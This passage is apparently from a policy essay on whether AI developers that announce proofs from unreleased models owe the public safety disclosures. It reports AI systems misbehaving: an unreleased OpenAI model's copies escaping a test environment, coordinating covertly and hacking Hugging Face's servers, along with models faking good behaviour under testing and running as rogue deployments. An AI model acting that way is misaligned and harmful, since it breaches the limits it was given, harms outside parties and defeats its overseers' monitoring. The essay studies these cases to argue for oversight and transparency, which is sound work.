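On 14 February, OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, first claimed six likely solutions, then withdrew one. On 20 February, OpenAI posted that the number was "at least five" and said it had changed its mind about the second problem after reading the organisers' commentary.

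OpenAI openly acknowledged that it had run the test loosely. Pachocki called the week a "chaotic sprint", according to Harvey. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry earlier strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and used ChatGPT to help with checking and formatting. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. After the 2025 Olympiad, Terence Tao had warned about several of these kinds of help.

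The model was still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could solve two of the problems when he tried it on them over a weekend. It solved at least three more as training continued, including two within two days of each other. A full system card written that week would soon have been out of date, so OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not writing one. But it could still have said whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and the post contains no safety information.

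OpenAI wrote that it was excited to bring the new capabilities to "future public models", without naming any. Readers of the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March, could not tell from the February post whether the two documents described the same model, related models or unrelated ones.

The organisers tightened the rules for the next round. Scientific American described the companies' February efforts as "opaque" and reported that only OpenAI and three academic groups accepted the stricter rules. Organisers can set conditions for publicity, as the informatics olympiad did in 2025, but companies can decline them.

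### The unit distance disproof

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface.

Placing n points one unit apart on a line gives n − 1 pairs at unit distance, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does a little better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

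OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ doesn't shrink as n grows, the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any chosen factor for large enough n. Erdős's grid can be described using numbers of the form a + bi, and the proof replaces these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. The exact answer is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3).

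OpenAI provided much better evidence for this claim than for its Olympiad result. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning and data on how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, and wrote that the same abilities would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It added that AI was about to take "a very serious role" in creative research, "most importantly AI research itself". OpenAI was therefore advertising progress towards automating AI research, which the major developers' safety frameworks treat as a danger to test for.

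The announcement reported no safety tests or safeguards. The closest it came was a remark that the progress "reinforces the urgency" OpenAI felt about understanding "the challenges of aligning very intelligent systems". The remark was about AI in general and did not describe how this model behaved.

OpenAI published its safety account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), 61 days later, on 20 July. The company disclosed that it had paused internal access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and had later restored limited access.

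OpenAI did not date the pause, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the May announcement. By 20 July, limited access had been back for "several weeks". Before restoring it, OpenAI had written new tests based on what it had seen, trained the model further, and built and tried out a new monitoring system. This must have taken some time, so the pause probably began in June at the latest and could well have begun before 20 May.

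Whether the pause came before or after the announcement matters for judging what OpenAI did. If the pause came first, OpenAI publicly celebrated a model it had recently taken away from its own staff. If it came afterwards, OpenAI made the announcement in good faith but then left the public with an incomplete picture. Either way, OpenAI had known about the behaviour for at least several weeks when it told the public, since it had already made its changes and restored access by then.

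OpenAI may have sensibly waited to describe the problem until it understood it and had working safeguards, though it didn't explain the timing. It deserves some credit for identifying the model. It could have described the same events without mentioning the Erdős result, and outsiders wouldn't have known that its most celebrated system was involved.

A system card published on 20 May might not have helped much, because OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour and a card based on them could have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI similarly argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything and that developers need to combine testing with limited, closely monitored use. That is a good reason not to rely on a single document published at one time, but it does little to justify publishing nothing in May. OpenAI could at least have described who was using the model and how it was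 monitoring them.

Readers of the May post could not have known that such use was an issue. OpenAI wrote that it had found the proof while evaluating the model on a collection of Erdős problems. In July it referred to "internal deployment", which goes beyond testing.

According to the July account, OpenAI responded with a new monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging one action at a time, and that can pause the model and alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them. To test the safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

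OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions or the share of actions caught, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. It acknowledged that a replay is an imperfect test because the model may act differently the second time. The account covers only misbehaviour during long tasks. It contains no results on biological weapons, for example, which a system card for a model this capable would normally include.

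California officials may have heard about the model sooner, through the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI had formally assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, one of those summaries should have covered the assessment.

### The ten Astra results

OpenAI made its next large announcement on 1 August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers ten problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. For instance, the model proved new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and showed that "non-sofic" groups exist, a central open question in group theory. It also showed that even approximate solutions to the closest vector problem are hard to find. That problem is related to the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, but because the result shows hardness,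 it was not an attack on that cryptography.

OpenAI published a Lean version of each proof along with the model's narration of its thinking. It also estimated the cost of the computing, which it had not done for the Olympiad, at roughly $2,000 based on the rates it charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's wording suggests that this was the total for all ten solutions, while Willison (2026) took it to mean the cost of each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Unreported failures had been a problem with the 2025 Olympiad too.

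The post has no safety information, but OpenAI identified the model as "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", so readers knew which system card to look for. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, 33 days after the post. Of OpenAI's three announcements so far in 2026, this one was the easiest to connect to a safety document.

However, the internal version in July may have had different training and weaker safeguards than the product that went on sale in September, just as Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think differed from the one it sold. This distinction faded once Astra was out. In the week of the release, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) credited the new model with results in six fields. OpenAI's August post had covered all six fields and credited the results to the internal version, so these are almost certainly the same results.

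On 8 September, five days after the date on the Astra card, OpenAI published another result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Willison noted that this too came from an unreleased model. A company that develops models this quickly can publish a card for one model and advertise another in the same week.

The dispute that followed was about credit. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of progress Buckmaster had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's internal model had solved a related problem independently, using a totally different method. As in 2025, the main argument was about whether a company had treated mathematicians fairly.

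### Anthropic's proofs

Anthropic began announcing results of this kind in the summer. On 10 August, it published *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which describes work on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis holds that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

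The post describes in unusual detail how a company's own staff use an unreleased model. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and downloaded 54 papers. Sumner contributed mostly messages such as "keep going".

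This is very different from a model writing proofs in an exam. Claude worked for a long time with software tools, internet access and little supervision of its mathematical choices. OpenAI had found problems with its own model under those conditions that spring or summer. Anthropic described how the subagents divided up the work, but not how it limited or monitored what they could do, and the post includes no other safety information.

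On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes the model as an unreleased "research" version. Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean proof, and the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

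Alpöge admitted to not having mastered all the mathematics involved. This doesn't put the result in doubt, because Lean checks every step of the proof, so people can accept it without trusting the model that helped write it. Most of the work a company gives a model internally has no such checker, so a correct proof is weak evidence that staff can rely on the model elsewhere.

The announcement came the day after Anthropic's record stock market debut. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reports that Alpöge consulted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before announcing the result, and that Alpöge acknowledged people might view the timing cynically. Whatever the reason for the date, investors can learn something from a result like this about models the company hasn't yet put on sale.

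Anthropic followed on 2 December with a five-page paper that names Claude as its only author. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (of the standard, "separable" kind) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An operator is a rule for moving the points of the space. Claude built one that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the Lean proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that it addresses the original question. Mathematicians had solved an easier version, for a broader class of spaces, in the 1980s.

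Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, adds that an internal research version of Claude found the argument on 14 November, using an idea from work OpenAI had published in October. Anthropic gave the date of the discovery but not the exact name of the model, so it is unclear whether the August, November and December results came from one model or several.

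Neither Antipov nor The Straits Times mentions any safety information published with the two proofs. Anthropic issues periodic risk reports that may cover models like these, but readers can't look up a model without its name.

Anthropic was more helpful in its account of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by hand. A team of agents wrote the Lean proof in a little under two weeks, using an internal research model that Anthropic described as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". Fable 5.1 has a long system card, so the comparison gave readers a starting point for assessing the internal model, but it doesn't establish that the two models had the same safety training or safeguards.

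The table shows what each developer published about the safety of its model. "Hard to match" means the developer didn't name the model, so readers can't easily tell which later document covers it, if any does.

| Result | Announced | Model | Safety information at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, First Proof | 14 February | Unnamed, still in training | None in the post of 20 February | Hard to match |
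| OpenAI, unit distance | 20 May | Unnamed, general-purpose | A general remark on alignment | Account of internal use after 61 days |
| OpenAI, ten results | 1 August | Internal version of Astra | None in the post | System card for GPT-6 Astra after 33 days |
| Anthropic, zeta function | 10 August | Research version of Claude | None in the post | Hard to match |
| Anthropic, Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Research version of Claude | None reported | Hard to match |
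| Anthropic, invariant subspaces | 2 December | Research version of Claude | None reported | Hard to match |

### When the warning came first

Anthropic, by contrast, had documented Claude Mythos Preview with a full system card, even though it withheld the model from general release in April. On 28 July, it announced research results from the same model. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two attacks that the model produced. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. This version scrambles data in fewer rounds than the versions used in practice.

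Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the model "(still) unreleased", but anyone alarmed by the attacks could look up what Anthropic had found when it tested the model's hacking abilities and alignment. The mathematical announcements came with no such document. Anthropic had more reason than usual to write one, since outside partners were using the model. But it had done the work by July, and having the document available when the results came out took no extra work.

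On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before telling the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Here the result itself was dangerous, since a published attack could help criminals even without access to the model. A proof about points on a plane carries no such risk, so OpenAI understandably handled the May result differently. But the statement shows that two fierce competitors can agree on what to disclose, and can brief officials about the work of unreleased models before publicizing it.

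Outside evaluators offer another way to learn about these models. In 2026, METR assessed internal models at more than one company. A system card can't provide this comparison, because each developer writes only about its own model and chooses when to publish the card.

### Fears inside the companies

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest models would ever be fit to release. For an Axios article published on 24 November, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

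Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Mills pointed out that unreleased models had already been involved in serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These accounts are mostly anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't easily judge from the article how many employees share the view. But the companies' replies did little to contradict it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

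Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the custom of publishing the main safety document at release. So is a proposal, favoured by some of Mills's sources, that the companies keep their most capable models to themselves and sell outsiders only particular products built on them. A release was at least possible for the May model, and a system card would normally be due then. If a company decides never to release a model, no system card falls due under this custom, and the public might know the model only from the theorems it has proved.

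## Whether advertising a model creates a duty to document its safety

None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to publish a safety document because it has announced a contest result or a proof. Whether it should publish one anyway is a question of principle. Nobody seems to have argued for such a duty in full, but it can be reconstructed from four claims, most of which someone has defended for another purpose:

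1. A model can cause serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. When a developer announces what an unreleased model can do, rivals, investors and governments change what they believe and sometimes what they do.
3. If the developer publishes only the favourable evidence, those people are poorly placed to judge the risk.
4. Once the ability is public, a short safety statement costs the developer little.

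If all four are true, a developer that advertises an unreleased model should publish a short safety statement at the same time.

This conclusion also needs a moral principle connecting risk with disclosure. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) supplies one: if developers impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing to reduce them. But that principle applies equally to a developer that has announced nothing. For publicity to matter, it has to provide a further reason for disclosure, and the last three claims are attempts to identify one.

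### Harm before release

METR lists three ways a model can do harm while nobody outside the company can use it. Thieves can steal its weights, staff can misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended aims, for instance by sabotaging research. Theft is a risk as long as the developer keeps the weights, even if it never runs the model again. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers must secure long before anyone uses them.

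This was mostly a prediction in January 2025. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model led a break-in at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was running copies of the model on very difficult hacking problems. Some copies got stuck, found a way onto the internet, exchanged notes on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch.

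There were earlier signs in May, when agents began leaving each other messages during training and one reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was.

The contest models of 2025 were probably much less dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. Models from the previous summer were presumably less capable, and skill at olympiad proofs is poor evidence of skill at hacking.

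But OpenAI and Google could have told outsiders this at the time. Instead, outsiders have to infer it from tests on other models more than six months later. The reassurance was also short-lived. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the Hugging Face break-in came about four months after its assessment ended.

Announcing a breakthrough may slightly increase the risk of theft, because potential thieves learn that the developer has something worth stealing. METR's 2025 essay mentions in a footnote that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some security.

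### Effects on rivals, investors and governments

The best evidence that the Olympiad result changed beliefs comes from OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI" and that "everyone gets to see where the frontier is". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog also drew a conclusion about another model, taking Sam Altman's statement to imply that GPT-5 might be "significantly behind" what OpenAI had internally.

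It is harder to show that anyone acted differently. Google brought its own announcement forward by a week, but that was a change in publicity rather than research. Epoch AI considered the July scores only incremental progress, so a well-informed rival or official may have seen no reason to change plans. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company revealed it had shifted a large amount of computing to internal use, competitors might speed up their AI research. A gold medal could have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured it.

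Changed beliefs are enough for the argument, though, because people act on them later. An official who learns in July that AI can write olympiad proofs may remember it when a bill comes up the following spring. Investors can act much sooner. Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann hypothesis proof, found with Claude, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

### One-sided evidence

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that policymakers can't set sensible goals for regulation without knowing how developers design and use their systems. They say regulators are often caught off guard. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

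*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that a misinformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should.

Capability announcements describe how powerful a model is but not how well its developer can control it. OpenAI announced its Erdős proof in May 2026, for instance, but only disclosed in July that it had paused access to the model because of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI also said in the May post that the same abilities would be useful in biology and AI research. A company that describes potential benefits in those fields but leaves out what it knows about the dangers there gives readers a much more lopsided picture than one that reports only an olympiad score.

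Readers can't infer from a developer's silence about safety that its results were bad, because by custom even developers with good results don't publish them alongside their announcements. A developer with excellent results therefore looks the same as one with alarming results. A sceptic might reply that sensible readers already make allowances because they know companies advertise their successes, but that doesn't help them tell these developers apart.

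It is also uncertain how much a developer's own safety statement would help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that the disclosures are accurate, and finds the same gap even in American nutrition labelling. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* says that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe may reason worse about whether it is.

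Even METR's 2026 assessment, which had unusually deep access, depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out, and each could redact information about itself. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by someone who ran the assessment, says that lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. A friend of the author compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking questions like "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

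These are good reasons to give a short statement limited weight, but weaker reasons to prefer no statement. Charnock and colleagues point out that regulators can use published reports as a written record if a company's claims turn out to be false or incomplete. Suppose a company writes that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found no cause for concern. If a later system card contradicts this, readers can identify the false claim, and in California the company may have broken the law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A general assurance that the company takes safety seriously is too vague to check.

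### What a safety statement costs

Charnock and colleagues also provide the best support for the claim that a statement takes little effort to produce, although they did not analyse the time, staff and resources required. They expect most of the effort to go into setting up a reporting process, with each later report taking comparatively little for a developer that already writes model cards and runs safety tests. Delaney and colleagues think reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, which would reduce the work further.

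Safety tests can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and soaring computing costs are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. A duty to run a full set of tests before every announcement would add to that strain. A short statement covering only the tests a developer has already run avoids this, and a developer that has run none can say so.

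In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many transparency mandates give users minimal benefit and threaten to overwhelm start-ups. Some smaller AI companies enter contests, as Harmonic did in 2025, so a duty to document every announced model would apply to them. California's law exempts smaller developers from its heavier requirements, and a similar exemption here would address most of Perault's objection.

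Often the main drawback of a safety statement for a developer would be the results it disclosed. A company can easily write that a model passed its tests, and doing so may even help sales. But even a short sentence saying that the model tried to escape from its test environment may alarm investors and attract regulators. Charnock and colleagues mention a further danger, that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Publishing a safety statement therefore does little harm to a developer with good results but could seriously harm one with bad results, whose statement the public most needs.

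### Experiments that nobody outside can use

A simpler view is that a developer owes the public nothing for an experiment. Google has followed something like this view, publishing technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI also presented its Olympiad model as an experiment. The view makes some practical sense, because many research models may never become products and a detailed account of a model still in training can be out of date within days.

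But the model that led the Hugging Face break-in was also an experiment. OpenAI had not intended to release it, and no customer could use it. A model can harm people outside a company even if they have no way of using it.

A model can be more dangerous while it is experimental. OpenAI ran the hacking tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that running models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests by a factor of more than 100.

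Dangerous work in other industries is also regulated before anything reaches the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviewed the rules for several of these industries, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Common features included risk evaluations, limits on internal access and the sharing of safety-critical information.

The defenders of experiments are right that nobody should expect a 200-page system card for every research model. But a developer that advertises an experiment has decided that it deserves the public's attention, and has often put some work into presenting it. OpenAI hired graders for its Olympiad proofs, so adding a paragraph on safety would have taken little extra work.

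### Rushed documents and misplaced attention

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a post from August 2025, Greenblatt opposes tying transparency requirements to a model's release because companies usually rush to release models. Anything they must finish first gets done quickly and badly, and wastes safety researchers' time. Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. A rule tied to release suggests that a model is safe until then, and makes it awkward to ask about models the company never releases.

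Greenblatt would prefer that companies report quarterly, or at least have some time after a release, such as a month, to publish. Companies would also have to report on some unreleased models, for example those that are clearly more capable than anything on sale and have been used internally for some time. They could delay publication, perhaps by a few months, to avoid leaking their plans.

The point about haste also applies to announcements, though less strongly. A company can usually postpone a blog post more easily than a product launch, and the IMO's coordinators had wanted developers to wait at least a week. But Google's response to OpenAI shows that companies also race to announce results. Rushing would do less harm to a short statement about tests already run than to a full system card.

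Greenblatt's point about where the risk lies is harder to answer. Posting a model's proofs online does not make the model more likely to deceive its developer, and the model a company advertises for its mathematics may not be its most dangerous one. If publicity determined which models needed safety documents, outsiders would learn most about the models companies wanted to promote.

Regular reports also have a weakness, as Greenblatt acknowledges, because a company may train a model and put it to work between two of them. Results for an earlier model then have to serve as evidence about the new one. That is reasonable if progress is fairly slow and the company's safety measures have some margin, ideally enough for any model it might train in the next six months. But OpenAI's First Proof model improved markedly during a short period of further training, so progress isn't always slow.

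### When a duty rewards silence

If the duty to document safety applies only to advertised models, a developer can avoid it by not advertising them. The public would then lose a valuable source of information, since it learned that such models existed from the Olympiad announcements. Without an announcement, a powerful model can exist for weeks before the public knows about it, as Delaney and colleagues note of Claude Mythos Preview.

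Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 from announcing a result and that documenting the model's safety costs either 3 or 12. Under a publicity trigger, the developer must document the model only if it announces the result, so it would choose silence if documentation costs 12. Under a capability trigger, it must document any model that reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not it announces anything.

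| Rule | Cost of documentation | Outcome if it announces | Outcome if it stays silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | None | 10 | 0 | Announce, without documentation |
| Publicity trigger | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Announce and document |
| Publicity trigger | 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Stay silent |
| Capability trigger | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 | Announce and document |
| Capability trigger | 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | −12 | Announce and document |

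When documentation costs 12, the publicity trigger leaves the public worse informed than no rule at all, because the developer avoids the cost by not announcing the model, and the public learns about neither its capability nor its safety results. Under the capability trigger, the developer pays the 12 whether or not it announces the model, so it announces whenever it gains anything by doing so.

This result assumes that the developer obeys the capability trigger. A dishonest developer could stay silent, skip the documentation and hope nobody notices. Kwon and Casper explain that this might work because outsiders can observe signs of external deployment but not internal deployment.

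If the penalty for an undocumented model is 20 and the chance of discovery is p, a developer that hides its model loses 20p on average. If documentation costs 12, announcing and documenting leaves the developer at −2, so hiding is better when the chance of discovery is below 10%. If documentation costs 3, the developer still announces, because that leaves it at 7 and hiding can't leave it above 0. When enforcement is this weak, developers make the same choices under the capability trigger as under the publicity trigger.

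The example also assumes that documentation lowers the developer's payoff by the same amount whether or not the developer announces its result. But bad news hurts a developer more when it is public, and California lets developers report on internal use confidentially. If a confidential report lowered the payoff by 1 and a public one by 12, the developer's payoff would be −1 if it stayed silent and −2 if it announced. It would therefore stay silent even under a perfectly enforced capability trigger, though officials would still receive the report.

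The reason documentation costs 12 also matters. If the cost comes from writing a full system card, regulators could reduce it by asking for a single page, which would remove most of the objection. If it comes from admitting bad results, a shorter document would hardly help, and a publicity trigger would lead the developers with the most worrying models to stop announcing them while those with good results continued.

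The benefit of announcing results may also change. Stix and colleagues expect competition to give companies more reason to keep their best systems to themselves and say little about them. If announcing a result ever did a company more harm than good, neither trigger would persuade it to announce, but a capability trigger would still lead to documentation. A reader replying to Greenblatt pointed out that rules tied to release could also discourage companies from releasing models publicly.

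In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been eager to announce mathematical results. When a company has settled a famous conjecture and investors are watching, the benefit of announcing it probably far outweighs the effort of writing a page about safety. Requiring that page would probably have prevented few of these announcements, except where the company had something alarming to report.

### Capability and internal use as triggers

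Ball and Kokotajlo, in their Foundation for American Innovation article, proposed requiring a developer to inform the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would not have to reveal how it achieved this, and the US government's AI Safety Institute could pass on the information without naming the company.

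This approach tracks danger more closely than one based on publicity, but it relies on the developer's own tests and definitions. Greenblatt doubts that companies' current thresholds are fine-grained enough. The thresholds also concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so an Olympiad gold medal would not have counted unless the same model had crossed one of them.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a system card before they deploy a highly advanced model internally, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Greenblatt expects that requirements that apply before internal deployment would make the rush worse, and that companies would resist being open about unreleased models.

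Charnock and colleagues describe a more general problem with tying reports to significant changes in a model's abilities or use. These reports could be more informative than reports on a fixed schedule, but officials would have to rely on developers to monitor themselves.

The table applies the three triggers to models from 2025 and 2026, and shows when each would have required documentation.

| Trigger | OpenAI's Olympiad model | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's model in the Hugging Face break-in |
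|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | At the announcement, 19 July 2025 | At the announcement, 7 April 2026 | Not before the break-in |
| Capability | Only if it crossed a danger threshold | Once tests showed its hacking ability | Perhaps only after the tests that led to the break-in |
| Internal use | Unknown, since OpenAI did not say whether staff used it for real work | Around 24 February 2026 | Not for training and testing alone |

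None of these triggers would clearly have produced a document before the Hugging Face break-in. The trouble started in training and continued during capability tests. Internal deployment normally means using a model for real work, so a trigger based on it could miss both stages. A capability trigger might have come too late, because the developer has to run the tests first. Regular reports on a company's training and testing, as well as its finished models, would have had a better chance of appearing before the break-in.

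The duty to publish a full safety document should depend on what a model can do and how the company uses it internally, because these are more closely related to the risk than publicity is. But once a company has advertised a model, it can no longer avoid questions by keeping the model's existence secret, and outsiders can easily check whether it has published anything about safety. That is enough to justify requiring a short safety statement with the announcement.

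## What a disclosure could contain, when and for whom

OpenAI could have met a loosely worded disclosure duty in July 2025 with one sentence about taking safety seriously. A useful safety statement has to answer specific questions. Three groups of researchers have proposed what a developer should report, to whom and how often, when outsiders can't use a model. Their proposals cover internal use, so they need some adapting for a model that a company has just advertised.

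### The questions worth asking

In 2026, Charnock and colleagues sorted the relevant information into four categories and gave example questions for each. They also considered what a developer might lose by answering them.

| Category | What the developer would report | What outsiders could learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, scores on tests of AI research skill, share of computing that goes to internal models | Whether abilities have jumped | Revealing a new model or a change of strategy |
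| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human steering, share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | How serious an accident could be | Revealing workflows and attracting scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | Whether the protections match the risk | Showing attackers where the gaps are |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behaviour, how often the rules change | Whether anyone would step in | Exposing weak internal processes |

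Many of the questions are hard to answer vaguely. On autonomy, for instance, a developer would state whether its models usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Companies have already published some facts of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before giving staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview, and reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from the model.

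Charnock and colleagues accept that answering everything would be a burden, so they recommend starting with four questions that they think offer a lot of information at little cost or risk:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in areas that matter, such as hacking?
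3. What safety measures apply to its internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question matters because a model that helps write training code could pass errors, or even deliberate sabotage, on to its successors. The share of changes that an expert reviews gives some idea of whether anyone would notice.

The question about abilities is the weakest of the four, because a developer can answer it "broadly" without giving any test results. A company with alarming results on biological weapons could write that its internal model was somewhat stronger in the sciences. For an advertised model, the developer should also have to state whether it has tested for the dangers named in its safety framework, and whether the model reached a threshold.

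Charnock and colleagues propose a new report whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They leave the definition of a significant change to later work, but they point to a test devised by Delaney and colleagues.

### When a new model needs a new report

Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. They consider the threat that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the threat that an employee or contractor misuses, steals or tampers with it. For each, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity.

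| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misbehaviour | Tests of hacking, AI research and the ability to reason covertly | Tests in which the model seems to be unwatched, and records of cheating | The model's permissions, the monitoring, and trials in which a model tries to beat the controls |
| Insiders | How much more an employee could do with this model than with public ones | Background checks and records of security violations | Who can use the model, copy its weights or run a version without safety filters |

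Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so convincing evidence against any one of them would in principle be enough. Delaney and colleagues still ask for evidence on all three, in case part of the argument fails. They expect arguments from a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about opportunity hold up best if the developer regularly attacks its own controls. Motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour during tests.

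For a contest model in 2025, the developer might only have needed to argue that the model lacked the means to cause harm. METR concluded that GPT-5's limited ability to act autonomously made certain sabotage tests unnecessary, and explained this openly. OpenAI might have been able to make a similar argument about its Olympiad model, if it had the supporting test results.

A developer would decide whether to report by working through three questions:

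- **Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released?** It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
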